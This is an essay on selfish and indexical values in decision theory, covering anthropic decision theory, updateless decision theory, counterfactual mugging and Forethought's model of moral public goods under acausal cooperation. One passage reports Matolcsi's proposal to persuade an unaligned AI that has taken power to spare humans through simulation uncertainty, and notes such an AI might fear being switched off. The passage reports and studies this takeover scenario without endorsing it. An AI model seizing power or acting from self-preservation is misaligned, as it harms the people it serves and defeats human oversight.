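The scan has her memories because she lived through the events. The distant duplicate has matching memories, but they come from its own childhood on its own planet, and its life would be the same if she had never existed. She could stop requiring a causal connection and count anyone whose memories continue from where hers stop, but then she would be close to caring about a type of person.

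Distant agents can benefit an egoist who cares about anyone exactly like her. Suppose Ann and Bo, the two egoists on unconnected planets, both have values of this kind. A starving duplicate of Bo lives near Ann, and a starving duplicate of Ann lives near Bo. Whoever feeds the nearby duplicate loses 1, and the other egoist gains 10. By the transfer condition, Ann and Bo should each feed the duplicate near them if their correlation is above 0.1. If they were instead choosing whose duplicates to create, with the same loss to the creator and the same gain to the person duplicated, they would have no more to gain than the queen who wants paperclips and the king who wants staples.

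An egoist need not care about a distant duplicate, whatever the facts about duplication are. Armstrong thinks one should infer a useful concept of identity from an agent's preferences, and that it is a mistake to settle what personal identity is first and then deduce what a selfish agent must want. In his view, different agents may end up with different concepts of identity.

### Selfish agents in anthropic decision theory

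Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) avoids assigning probabilities to one's location. Agents whose decisions are linked ask which choice would be best if they all made it, using only the probabilities an outsider would give to each world. This is simplest when the agents share a goal and harder when they are selfish copies who, like Ann and Bo, disagree about which outcome is best.

His test case begins with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, one person is created. If it lands tails, two people are created, in identical rooms. Each person can pay £*x* for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Someone who wants to maximize the total winnings expects ½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*), so she should pay up to £2/3. Someone who wants to maximize the average expects ½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*), so she should pay up to £1/2.

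For selfish agents, Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White and distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty. A psychologically selfish Beauty also cares only about Beauty if both exist, but if only one person exists, she counts that person as herself. Their payoffs if everyone buys the coupon are:

| Outcome | Probability | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty |
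|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Highest price worth paying | | £2/3 | £1/2 |

Neither woman gives the other anything, so this is not cooperation. But the prices match those of someone betting on SIA and SSA respectively, and the same difference affects gains from simulators. With 99 possible simulated duplicates, a physically selfish agent should give up *s* for a possible reward of just over 4*s*, while a psychologically selfish one should require about 202*s*.

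An earlier version of Armstrong's paper set the price at 1/2 for selfish agents in general. The blogger Beluga, in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, argues that it should be 2/3. Beluga imagines that each of two cells contains a gnome before the coin toss, and that each gnome adopts the goals of any human who appears in its cell. For a gnome, the two possible cells and two possible coin results make four equally likely cases. A human appears in the gnome's cell in three of them, and the coin lands tails in two of those three. So a gnome who sees a human should assign tails a probability of 2/3 and advise the human to pay up to 2/3. This is ordinary updating on evidence, since the gnome exists however the coin lands, and Beluga sees no reason for the human to ignore the advice.

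The argument requires two gnomes even if the coin lands heads. If the coin also determined the number of gnomes, each gnome would be certain to see a human, so seeing one would no longer be evidence for tails. The gnome in the empty cell represents the possibility that the egoist never exists. A physically selfish Beauty assigns that possibility a payoff of zero, while a psychologically selfish one doesn't recognize it, so the argument doesn't establish which kind of selfishness an egoist should have.

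Causal theorists object instead to the principle Armstrong needs to extend his results to selfish agents, which is that agents should choose alike in any two situations with the same possible linked decisions and the same payoffs. He admits that this seems to assume EDT, and suggests treating it as a deal that all selfish agents would like everyone to follow. But a follower of CDT can want everyone to follow it and still deny that this gives her a reason to follow it herself.

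### Learning where one is

If Dr. Evil finds out that he is on the moon, *p* falls to zero and he can launch his bomb without fearing torture. If Dup finds out that he is Dup, he will surrender at once, but his surrender won't protect the Earth.

The egoist who might be simulated has an expected gain of 5*s* only while she is unsure whether she is simulated. If she learns that she is unsimulated, her expected gain is zero and she should keep her money. If she learns that she is simulated but doesn't yet know what the simulator has decided, it rises to 500*s*. But if selfish simulators usually find out that they are unsimulated before they choose, they won't pay, and those they simulate will get nothing.

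Learning her location can also change how much a selfish agent is willing to bet. In Armstrong's coin case, suppose that the only person created after heads is always in room 1, and that anyone in room 1 may buy a ticket that pays £1 on heads. Before she knows her room, a psychologically selfish Beauty thinks that after tails she has an even chance of being in room 2 and paying nothing, so she plans to pay up to £2/3. Once she learns that she is in room 1, she will pay only up to £1/2, so she would refuse a 60p ticket that she had planned to buy.

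An agent who cares about anyone exactly like her has less to lose from learning which planet she is on, because she values her duplicates' consumption even when she knows which one she is. But duplicates who learn different things are no longer exactly alike. Unless she also cares about people who are almost like her, the news could leave her with no duplicates to care about.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes a bargain designed around this problem. If humans manage to build AI that shares their goals, their descendants would simulate societies on the verge of building AI. The descendants would give ten real planets to any simulated AI that took power but spared its humans. An unsimulated AI that couldn't tell whether it was simulated would then have a reason to give up one planet, the Earth. Before the AI is clever enough to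 find out whether it is simulated, it must modify itself so that it never harms humans, because an AI that knew it was unsimulated could expect no reward.

Matolcsi expects the bargain to work even better on an AI that cares only about its own survival, because it would lose little by sparing one planet and could fear being switched off. The simulators would reward the AI because they want humans to survive elsewhere, so they wouldn't need to doubt their own location. The researcher Nate Soares objects that humans may have only a tiny chance of ever being able to provide the reward. The selfish AI would then calculate that its chance of being in a rewarding simulation is far smaller than 1%.

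## Do indexical values survive an agent's own reflection?

Armstrong's psychologically selfish Beauty planned to buy a 60p ticket, then refused it once she learned her room number. Someone who foresees such a reversal and can alter her own values may want to prevent it. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, thinks indexical values in general have this problem. In Dai's terms, they are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who had them and could change them would do so.

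### The copying case

Dai's simplest example comes from the discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?* (Dai 2011). An egoist is about to step into a copying machine. Two people will come out, and one of them will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other.

Beforehand, the egoist thinks she is equally likely to end up as either person. Her expected pleasure is ½ × 1 = 0.5 if the chooser takes the 1 unit and ½ × 2 = 1 if the chooser gives the other person 2 units, so she wants the chooser to give. But the chooser will know which of the two she is. Taking gets her 1 unit and giving gets her nothing, so she will take.

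Evidential reasoning doesn't remove the conflict, because only one person has a choice and her decision is not evidence about anyone else's. If both had the same choice, then under the transfer condition each should give whenever their correlation was above 0.5, as it easily would be for fresh copies. With a single chooser, the egoist's only remedy is to change her values before she enters the machine so that each copy will care about the other, which is better by her own selfish standard than staying selfish.

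This assumes she counts both people as continuing her life. If an egoist cares only about her present body and knows that the original will be the one choosing, she wants the original to take the 1 unit both before and after the copying.

### Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

Dai's original argument relied on a puzzle from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009). Omega, an honest being that reliably predicts people's choices, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over $100 after tails. You knew nothing about the game until after the toss, so you couldn't commit to paying in advance, and you will never meet Omega again. Nesov adds that the coin lands tails in nearly every branch of a quantum multiverse, so almost no other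 version of you receives the $10,000.

Before the toss, a plan to pay would have been worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse would have been worth nothing. After tails, paying only costs $100. An agent following either CDT or EDT would refuse, because paying can't cause a reward and, once the agent knows the coin landed tails, isn't evidence of one either.

Followers of both theories would still have wanted to commit to paying if they had heard about the game early enough. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, a follower of EDT would commit at any time before learning the result. A follower of CDT would commit only before Omega had examined her, because a later commitment couldn't affect the prediction. The entry also notes that followers of either theory might pay if they thought they could be a simulation that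 Omega was running to make its prediction. But this wouldn't give a strict egoist a reason to pay, since the $10,000 would go to the person outside the simulation.

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a rule under which the agent pays, now known as updateless decision theory (UDT). In its later form, the agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility according to her prior beliefs, where a policy specifies what to do after every possible observation. She then does what that policy prescribes for her actual observation. An EDT agent who observes *o* chooses the act *a* that maximizes E[*U* | *o*, *a*], while a UDT agent chooses the policy *π* that maximizes E[*U* | *π*]. Suppose the agent has $100 when Omega arrives. If her policy is to pay, she ends up with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If her policy is to refuse, she has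 $100 either way.

Dai's first version chose each act separately, so an agent could coordinate badly with herself. Suppose she sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20, but gets nothing if she would have asked for a different amount after the other result. She might ask for $10 because she expects that she would have asked for $10 after the other result. If she chose a whole policy instead, she would ask for $20 after either result.

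UDT assigns utility to complete histories of the world. In the notation of centered worlds, its utility function is *v*(*w*), which does not depend on the individual *i* marked as "me". The theory avoids the problem of indexical values by assuming that the agent has none, as Dai (2023) acknowledges in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*.

### Three ways to build an egoist

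In the 2011 essay, Dai asks how anyone could design a selfish agent and finds three possibilities.

| What fixes the agent's utility | Does the chooser give after copying? | Does it pay Omega? | Would it want to change itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own perceptions | No | No | Yes |
| A built-in description of the agent | Yes, if both copies fit | Yes | No |
| Concern that narrows with each observation | No | No | Yes |

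An agent whose utility depends on its perceptions wants its own future experiences to go well. Dai's example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that maximizes the reward it receives. Once such an agent sees tails, it drops every hypothesis on which the coin landed heads, so it no longer has any reason to pay. Some commenters doubted that AIXI's response to Omega is well defined. AIXI considers only worlds a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself, so it can't represent an accurate prediction of its own behavior. Dai offered the copying case as an objection that is easier to accept.

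An agent with a built-in description follows UDT and values the welfare of whoever fits the description. It can learn who fits, but this can't change what it values. It cares as much about the person who would have seen heads as about the one who saw tails, so it pays Omega and has no reason to expect its later self to disagree with it.

The agent whose concern narrows starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Eventually it cares only about itself and any duplicates whose lives have matched its own so far. When it sees tails, it stops caring about the version of itself that would have seen heads. When it learns, after leaving the copying machine, that it is the chooser, it stops caring about the other copy. Before each observation it cares about both versions of itself, so it would want to prevent the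 change in its values.

Humans can't have started with a built-in description of themselves, because no baby's brain contains a detailed one. Dai therefore thinks that if people have selfish values, they either have one of the two unstable designs or once had one and have since changed themselves into agents with a fixed description.

### Freezing or rewinding

An AI whose concern narrows would judge any change to its values by the values it has now, so it would replace them with a fixed description of whoever it currently cares about. Dai points out that humans don't judge themselves only in this way. Someone might decide on philosophical grounds that her concern should never have narrowed, and rewind her values to an earlier stage. If she rewound them to before her first observation, she would care about everyone and no longer be selfish. Dai also considers keeping the inconsistent values,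 perhaps because people don't want their way of making decisions to be too alien. Dai doesn't choose among the three options.

Freezing can make acausal cooperation possible for a former egoist. If her description contains only traits that a stranger could recognize, agents in another galaxy can help anyone there who fits it. The transfer from them to her can now be above zero, as it was when Ann and Bo each cared about anyone exactly like themselves, but its size depends on how many people fit the description.

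Rewinding goes much further. Someone who cares about everyone gains whenever a distant cooperator makes anyone better off. If the cooperators have all rewound their values too, they may have little left to trade because they want much the same thing, though they could still disagree about what makes a life go well.

But the copying case gives an egoist no reason to rewind. She wants her future copies to care about each other because she may become either of them. She won't become a stranger or a duplicate who has always lived on another planet, and she already knows she is neither. Caring about them would require a sacrifice and bring her nothing she now values. The argument for rewinding needs a further premise, such as that it was arbitrary to stop caring about people just because they saw something different.

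### Pointing to oneself

One commenter on Dai's essay replied that a brain can point to its owner without describing her. A computer's memory may hold a number that gives the position of some data in a file. The number still works if someone moves the whole computer, but on another computer it would pick out different data. In the same way, a goal stored in someone's brain can be about her simply because the brain is hers. This would explain how people can be selfish from the start. Another commenter suggested that people care about their own pains because those are the only pains they feel, but Dai replied that this is the perception-based design and is unstable in the same way.

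The machine copies the egoist's pointer along with everything else, so afterwards each copy's pointer refers to that copy, and the conflict remains. To avoid it, the egoist would have to fix what her pointer refers to before the copying, for example as everyone who continues the life she is living now. Both copies would then value the same people, and the chooser would give.

An egoist who fixes her pointer in this way has stable values that distant agents still can't serve. Like a parent's concern for Maria, her goal doesn't extend to a duplicate in another galaxy. So even if Dai is right that ordinary selfish values are unstable, the values that replace them may be of no use for acausal cooperation.

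### Whether refusing is a mistake

Commenters on Nesov's puzzle disagreed about whether to pay. One defended paying by imagining that Omega instead tells you the coin landed heads, but you get nothing because you would have refused to pay after tails. You would then wish you were someone who pays. The commenter argued that if you want to be such a person, you have to pay when the coin lands tails.

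Another commenter imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Whether it is better to be someone who pays then depends on your prior beliefs about which being you will meet. With Nesov's amounts, if you meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, paying is the better policy when 4,950 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 10,000 × *p*, or when *p* is below about 33%. This doesn't show that a person facing Omega should refuse.

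In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni denies that a later self must carry out an earlier self's plan. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the player can see whether the large sum is there. Her earlier self may have wanted her to take only one box, but if that self didn't bind her, leaving the second box can no longer make the large sum more likely. DiGiovanni contrasts this with promising a friend to keep a secret, where conscience gives the later self a reason of her own to keep the promise.

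The same reply applies to the copying case. If nobody bound the chooser, she gains nothing by giving. But this doesn't refute Dai's main claim, since the egoist would still have changed her values beforehand if she could. DiGiovanni argues that a later self isn't irrational merely because an earlier self would have wanted to change her. *How to not do decision theory backwards* (DiGiovanni 2026) adds that a strong intuition that one should do something in a particular case is not itself a reason to do it. On that view, it isn't enough to find it obvious that the chooser should give, or that one should refuse Omega. Someone who thinks the chooser should give has to explain why the earlier self's preferences have authority over her.

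### Updating on where one is

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, argues that someone can learn from her own position in the world and still reason evidentially. The main objection is that such a person will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. In a case from Briggs (2010), scientists toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once after heads and twice after tails, and she can't tell the wakings apart. They offer her one bet on Sunday, before she sleeps, and another at each waking. The following amounts fit Briggs's recipe:

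| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet at each waking | −$19 | +$6, twice |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

On Sunday, the first bet has an expected value of ½ × 17 − ½ × 14 = $1.50. When Beauty wakes, the self-indication assumption gives her a credence of 2/3 in tails. Under EDT, accepting the second bet is evidence that she also accepts it at the other waking, so she counts $12 for tails and expects ⅔ × 12 − ⅓ × 19, or about $1.67. She therefore takes both bets and loses $2 whether the coin landed heads or tails.

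DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, then on waking she has good reason to think tails likely, and the second bet is a good one by her current beliefs. The plan that looked best on Sunday gives her no reason to turn down the second bet, because she is no longer in that position. Similarly, someone who can commit before Omega's toss should do so, but someone who first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails should keep her $100.

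The guaranteed loss also depends on what Beauty values. If she cared only about money from her present waking, she would count $6 for tails instead of $12. The second bet would then have an expected value of about −$2.33, and she would refuse it.

DiGiovanni describes another case in which an egoist does worse by not updating. Ten people enter a room, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket; if it lands tails, all ten do. Suppose each person in a red jacket can accept a bet that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Before the jackets appear, a selfish person expects to lose $0.25 by planning to accept (0.05 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25). If she then sees that she has a red jacket but keeps her credence in heads at one half, she expects to gain $2 and accepts. If she updates, her credence in heads falls to 1/11 and she expects to lose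 about $0.45, so she refuses, as she would have planned.

If DiGiovanni is right, an egoist can reason evidentially, learn where she is and remain an egoist, but she then has no more to gain from agents beyond her horizon than she did before reflecting.

### Which earlier self?

In a comment on DiGiovanni's essay, Dai replied that agents able to change themselves will often choose to become updateless and give up indexical values. Most agents in the universe, at most moments of their lives, would then descend from agents who had done this. Dai found it strange that updating could be correct if almost nobody did it. DiGiovanni did not find this strange, because those agents, unlike us, had predecessors who bound them.

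They also disagreed about how far back an agent should go. DiGiovanni thinks that someone who becomes updateless should use the beliefs she has at that moment, which reflect everything she has learned so far. Dai asked why she shouldn't use the beliefs she had at fifteen. If she had known about UDT then, she might have resolved to follow it, and she could treat her failure to do so as an accident she can now correct. DiGiovanni answered that this failure would be a mistake only from the younger self's point of view. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* (Diffractor, 2024) recommends deferring to the most recent earlier self who could have made a binding commitment and had a view about its results, because later selves know more. That rule concerns beliefs, but if it also applied to values, it would rule out rewinding them to before the first observation.

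Dai's 2023 list of open problems in decision theory begins with the inconsistency of indexical values. One commenter compared this inconsistency to hyperbolic discounting, in which people prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, but change their minds when the $100 is close. On this view, it always makes sense to commit to caring about one's copies, and a rational agent's conflicting selves should negotiate a settlement. Dai still considered most of the listed problems wide open, and said in the 2024 discussion that little had changed since the 2011 essay.

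In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch conditions, for several versions of UDT, under which agents that maximize expected utility would preserve their own properties over time. In a discussion of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai mentioned the work on decision theory and acausal trade by researchers around CLR, but was unsure how much of it was progress.

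## What changes if a mostly selfish agent also values something widely shared?

Even a faint concern for something that others also value can give a mostly selfish agent a reason to cooperate acausally. A pure egoist has nothing to gain from distant agents, because they can't add to her consumption. If an agent also cares slightly about happy lives, wherever they are, distant agents can promote something she values. Each may add very little by her standards, but there may be many of them.

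Forethought's essay on moral public goods, by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, models mostly selfish agents who also value something widely shared. Each agent can spend her resources on simulations of herself or on "consensium". She values simulations of herself highly but places almost no value on simulations of anyone else. Consensium, which everyone values a little, stands for whatever best satisfies the values people share, such as civilizations full of flourishing people.

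### A million galaxies

Suppose that a million people each own a distant galaxy, and each values a galaxy full of simulations of herself at 1 and a galaxy of consensium at 0.001. If everyone simulates themselves, each owner gets 1. If everyone produces consensium, each gets 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. Each owner is a thousand times better off by her own standards, although she has given up the simulations she values most.

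This is the donation game again. If the other 999,999 owners produce consensium, an owner who simulates herself instead gets 999.999 from their galaxies and 1 from her own, which is more than the 1,000 she would get by joining them. If nobody else produces consensium, she gets 1 by simulating herself and 0.001 by producing it. Whatever the others do, she does better by 0.999 if she simulates herself.

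Paul Christiano calls something like consensium a "moral public good". Many people want it to exist for moral reasons, but nobody values it enough to pay for it alone. Forethought traces the idea to Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), which argues that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did. In *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969), Hochman and Rodgers built a model in which redistribution benefits people because their utility depends partly on how others fare. According to *The Hardest of All the Problems*, a history of their theory, treating income transfers as a public good let economists argue for redistribution on grounds of efficiency.

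Friedman gave as his motive that he was "distressed by the sight of poverty". Someone who only wants to be rid of that distress has an indexical value, so she gains nothing when people relieve poverty in a galaxy she will never see. The same is true of someone who wants the warm glow of having helped, which Forethought counts as a private good because only givers can enjoy it. An agent can benefit from distant consensium only if she wants it to exist even if she never sees it or contributes to it.

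Funding a moral public good together is one form of moral trade. The usual examples involve people with different moral concerns. In *Moral Trade*, Paul stops eating meat, which he wouldn't do for the animals' sake, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty, which she wouldn't do for that cause alone. The bargain between the suffering reducer and the art lover in ECL is similar.

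Such bargains can bring only modest gains when people value goods linearly, meaning that twice as much is always twice as good. If two people own a galaxy each, each can at best get nearly all the possible value of both galaxies, which is about twice what she could get alone. A hundredfold gain would require a galaxy design that a hundred people all considered close to ideal, and Forethought doubts that one usually exists. With consensium, everyone can produce the same thing, so adding more people is easy.

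### The multiplier

Now suppose the owners will never be in contact. They can't sign a contract, and no government can tax them all, but their decisions may still be correlated.

Let a dollar's worth of an agent's idiosyncratic good be worth 1 to her, and a dollar's worth of consensium *v*. Let *c* be her correlation with another agent in this choice. If she moves a dollar from her idiosyncratic good to consensium, she gets *v* from her own dollar. Under EDT she also expects *c* × *v* from each agent who shares her consensus value. Her gain is

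*v* × (1 + the sum of *c* over the others who share her consensus value)

She loses 1 from her own dollar. If any other agents share her idiosyncratic value, she also loses *c* for each of them, because they have become less likely to produce something she wants. Her loss is

1 + the sum of *c* over the others who share her idiosyncratic value

The multiplier, *M*, is the bracket in the first expression divided by the whole of the second. Moving the dollar pays if

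*v* × *M* > 1

The 1 in each count represents the agent herself, who is certain to move her own dollar. Forethought gives a simpler ratio, the number of correlated agents who share her consensus values divided by the number who share her idiosyncratic ones, and adds that each agent should be weighted by correlation. Including the agent herself matters most when nobody else shares her idiosyncratic value, because the denominator would otherwise be zero.

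If the decisions of all million galaxy owners are perfectly correlated and none values another's simulations, *M* is 1,000,000 and *v* × *M* is 1,000, the same thousandfold gain they could get from an enforceable agreement. A follower of CDT sets every *c* to zero, so her *M* is 1 and she funds consensium only if she values it more than her own good.

Some agents who like consensium may still value it so little that they would never fund it, whatever their choice indicated about others. Another agent's decision to fund it is then no evidence about what they will do, so their *c* is zero and they add nothing to the multiplier.

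### Why indexical values raise the multiplier

If the agent's idiosyncratic value is her own consumption, no other agent shares it, so the denominator of the ratio is exactly 1. This makes the multiplier as large as it can be for a given set of correlated agents who share her consensus value.

Suppose a billion other agents share her slight concern for consensium and her correlation with each is 1%. Then *M* is 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000,000, or about ten million. If *v* is one in a million, *v* × *M* is about 10, so she should fund consensium.

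The expected payoffs show where the gain comes from. Say that each of the others has a 51% chance of funding consensium if she does and a 50% chance if she doesn't:

- Consuming her dollar: 1 + 0.50 × 1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 501
- Funding consensium: 0.000001 + 0.51 × 1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 ≈ 510

The agent's own contribution to consensium is worth almost nothing to her. But if she gives up 1 unit of consumption to contribute, she expects 10 more units of value from ten million additional contributors.

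If *v* is zero, consuming the dollar is worth 1 and funding consensium is worth 0, however large *M* is. So she should keep the dollar even if *M* were 10<sup>30</sup>, a size Forethought considers possible.

Indexical values therefore block cooperation when an agent has no others, but strengthen the case for it when she also values something widely shared. Both results follow from the agent's indifference to other people's consumption. Suppose a billion strangers give up some of their consumption to fund consensium. A pure egoist cares about neither their loss nor the consensium they produce. An agent who also cares slightly about consensium values what they produce and is still indifferent to their loss.

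An agent loses more by funding consensium if her idiosyncratic value is not indexical. Suppose she values simulations of anyone exactly like her, and a thousand of the billion other agents are exact copies who correlate with her perfectly. If she funds consensium, she should expect all thousand to stop simulating people of her type. The ratio's denominator rises from 1 to 1,001, and *M* falls from about ten million to about ten thousand. If *v* is one in a million, she should keep simulating herself, although the agent who cares only about her own consumption should switch. Forethought notes that some people may value only simulations causally downstream of themselves. Distant copies can't produce those, so for these people the denominator would be 1 again.

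The size of the universe also affects the two agents differently. If there were ten times as many agents of every kind, the multiplier for the agent who values her own consumption would be about ten times larger. For the agent who values her type, both halves of the ratio would grow about tenfold, so her multiplier would hardly change. In a large enough universe, then, any *v* above zero would be enough for the first agent, but the second would still need a *v* of about one in ten thousand. The three authors disagree about how large the multiplier is for values that distant agents can share.

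If the multiplier is very large, how selfish people are may matter little, as long as they care at least a bit about something shared. With *M* at ten million, someone who values consensium half as much as her own consumption should spend everything on it, and so should someone who values it only a millionth as much as her own consumption. Someone who values it a billionth as much should spend nothing on it.

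All these results use expected values. A correlation of 1% might mean that each of a billion agents is one percentage point more likely to contribute if she does, so she can be almost sure of about ten million extra contributors. It might instead mean that there is a 1% chance that all billion decide as she does and a 99% chance that their choices are unrelated to hers. The multiplier is the same, but in the second case she will probably give up her dollar for nothing. Anyone reluctant to stake much on small probabilities has a reason to treat the two cases differently.

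### Free-riding

If galaxy owners' decisions aren't correlated, each owner wants everyone else to fund consensium while she simulates herself. A government can solve this problem with taxes. Forethought had hoped that voluntary contracts could solve it too, but now doubts that they can.

In an assurance contract, people pay only if enough of them sign. Suppose that a thousand people value consensium 1% as much as their own good, and the contract takes effect if 90% sign. If it does, each signer pays $1 for consensium worth $9 to her. But everyone would rather be among the 10% who don't sign. In the equilibrium that Forethought calculates, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract takes effect only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value consensium only a thousandth of a percent as much as their own good, the chance that the contract takes effect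 is about 0.001%, even though each signer would get $900 of value for $1.

People might even alter themselves to stop caring about consensium. Contract designers would then not bother to include them, and they could let others provide what they had originally wanted. Since everyone who cares about consensium has the same incentive, the contract might end up with no signers.

Forethought concludes that free-riding isn't an option under ECL, because an agent who refuses to pay gets evidence that others refuse too. This is strictly true only when correlation is perfect. At a correlation of 1%, the selfish agent expects half a billion others to fund consensium whether or not she does, so she could benefit without contributing. She pays because ten million more contributors are worth more to her than the dollar. The same reasoning should discourage her from changing her values to avoid paying,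 since that would be evidence that correlated agents were changing theirs.

### Who holds the power

Forethought also works through a case with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person's utility is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)*g*

where *x* is her spending on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is her spending on self-simulations, and *g* is everyone's total spending on consensium. She values self-simulations 5 billion times as much as consensium.

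| Who decides | Basics | Self-simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | The rest | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

An extra dollar of basics is worth 1/(2√*x*) to someone who has already spent $*x* on them. At $400 this falls to 0.025, the value of a dollar of self-simulations, so a person acting alone spends any further money on self-simulations. When all 10 billion people act together, each dollar she spends on consensium is matched by everyone else, for a total of $10 billion. That total is worth 0.05 to her, twice as much as a dollar of self-simulations, so she stops buying basics at $100 and spends the rest on consensium.

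The dictator funds no consensium because nobody else on Earth has the money to match her contributions. Under ECL, however, distant agents can match them. If her multiplier were also 10 billion, she too would spend $100 on basics and everything else on consensium. Forethought therefore expects that if people accept ECL, the funding of consensus goods will depend much less on how power is distributed on Earth.

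The answer could still depend somewhat on the agent's wealth, because the multiplier treats all agents as having the same amount to spend. Suppose the agent with a billion partners and a correlation of 1% had a thousand times as much money as each of them. Their contributions would be a thousand times smaller relative to hers, and her multiplier would fall from about ten million to about ten thousand. A *v* of one in a million would no longer be enough. A dictator therefore needs either partners about as rich as she is or a very large number of poorer ones.

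### Does utility have to be linear?

So far the agents have valued both consensium and their main selfish good linearly. Forethought gives several arguments for taking linear preferences seriously. Very rich people will soon satisfy any wants that have a limit, and will do most of their spending on wants that don't. In population ethics, if the value of doing good here doesn't depend on how much good exists in distant galaxies, on some standard assumptions value must be linear in population size. And even if extra consensium gradually becomes less valuable as the total grows, someone who can affect only a tiny part of the total will value her own effect almost linearly.

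That last argument is weaker under ECL, because the agent is also considering what a vast number of others will do. Suppose she values the logarithm of all the consensium in the universe. A rise from 50% to 51% in the share of agents who fund it is worth ln(0.51/0.50), or about 0.02, to her, whether there are a billion agents or a trillion. A larger universe therefore no longer gives her a stronger reason to contribute.

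The next table shows what share of her budget an agent would spend on consensium under three kinds of preferences. In one case she is the only agent, and in the other she is one of a million perfectly correlated agents with equal budgets. Her own good, *x*, is her consumption.

| Utility | Share if she is the only agent | Share if she is one of a million |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + 0.001*g* | None | All |
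| √*x* + 0.001√*g* | One millionth | One half |
| ln *x* + 0.001 ln *g* | About 0.1% | About 0.1% |

With square roots, the ratio of her spending on consensium to her spending on herself is 0.001² × *M*, which is 1 when *M* is a million. With logarithms, multiplying *g* by a million only adds a constant to her utility, so she has no reason to change how she divides her money.

People today may be closest to the logarithmic case. Forethought notes that people who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought seldom give it a much larger share of their income. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that billionaires give only a slightly larger share to charity than the middle class does. This could be because people set aside a fixed share for good causes, or because selfish wants can keep growing with wealth, as they would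 for someone who collected galaxies. If selfish and unselfish wants are both linear, a large enough multiplier would redirect all of a person's spending, whereas with fixed shares it would redirect none.

One way to explain fixed shares is to treat a person as two parts, one selfish and one altruistic, that bargain over her budget. As Forethought points out, the altruistic part in this model cares about how much she herself spends on the good cause, not how much everyone spends. That makes her giving a kind of idiosyncratic good. Someone who wants only to do her own part gains nothing when distant agents do theirs, so her *v* is zero for the purposes of ECL, however generous she is. Charitable giving is therefore weak evidence that most people have the kind of concern the multiplier needs.

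### Is there a consensus good?

People seem to agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against expecting this agreement to last. These goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while having very different ultimate aims. Once everyone has plenty, those aims will matter more. For example, a life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might become uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which would look poor to someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying one's desires. Much of the present agreement also resembles the agreement between Ann and Bo. If each wants their own health, neither gains from the other's.

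Social pressure also explains some of the agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. No such pressure exists between galaxies that will never be in contact, so agreement that arose this way on Earth gives us little reason to expect the same values elsewhere. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Their values may diverge as they do more, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten meters but far apart after a hundred miles.

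The multiplier can be large enough even if most agents don't share the consensus value. The agent with a billion potential partners, a correlation of 1% and a *v* of one in a million needs about a tenth of them to share hers. If only one in a thousand does, *M* falls to about ten thousand and she should keep her money. She might also do better with a narrower good that fewer agents value but she values more.

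Agents whose unselfish concerns have nothing in common can still trade, as Victoria and Paul did. Diminishing returns help because an agent's first dollars for someone else's cause can do more good than her last dollars for her own. In Treutlein's model, two types of agent start with equal resources and can invest in each other's values. The gains from trade are larger with logarithmic returns than with square-root returns. The gains shrink as agents estimate the other type to be rarer, roughly with the square of its estimated frequency under square-root returns and more slowly under logarithmic returns. A selfish agent can join such a trade if she has some unselfish concern that others can help with, even an unusual one.

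Agents who cooperate may also fund things she dislikes. Some might spend resources punishing wrongdoers far more than she thinks right, and each of them would reduce the multiplier. Forethought doesn't expect this to outweigh the gains, because most people's values are not directly opposed. Someone could also pressure a whole group by threatening to produce something they all hate. Forethought doubts that such threats would leave the group worse off overall by its own standards, but agents who care mainly about preventing bad outcomes would face the risk without gaining as much from the cooperation.

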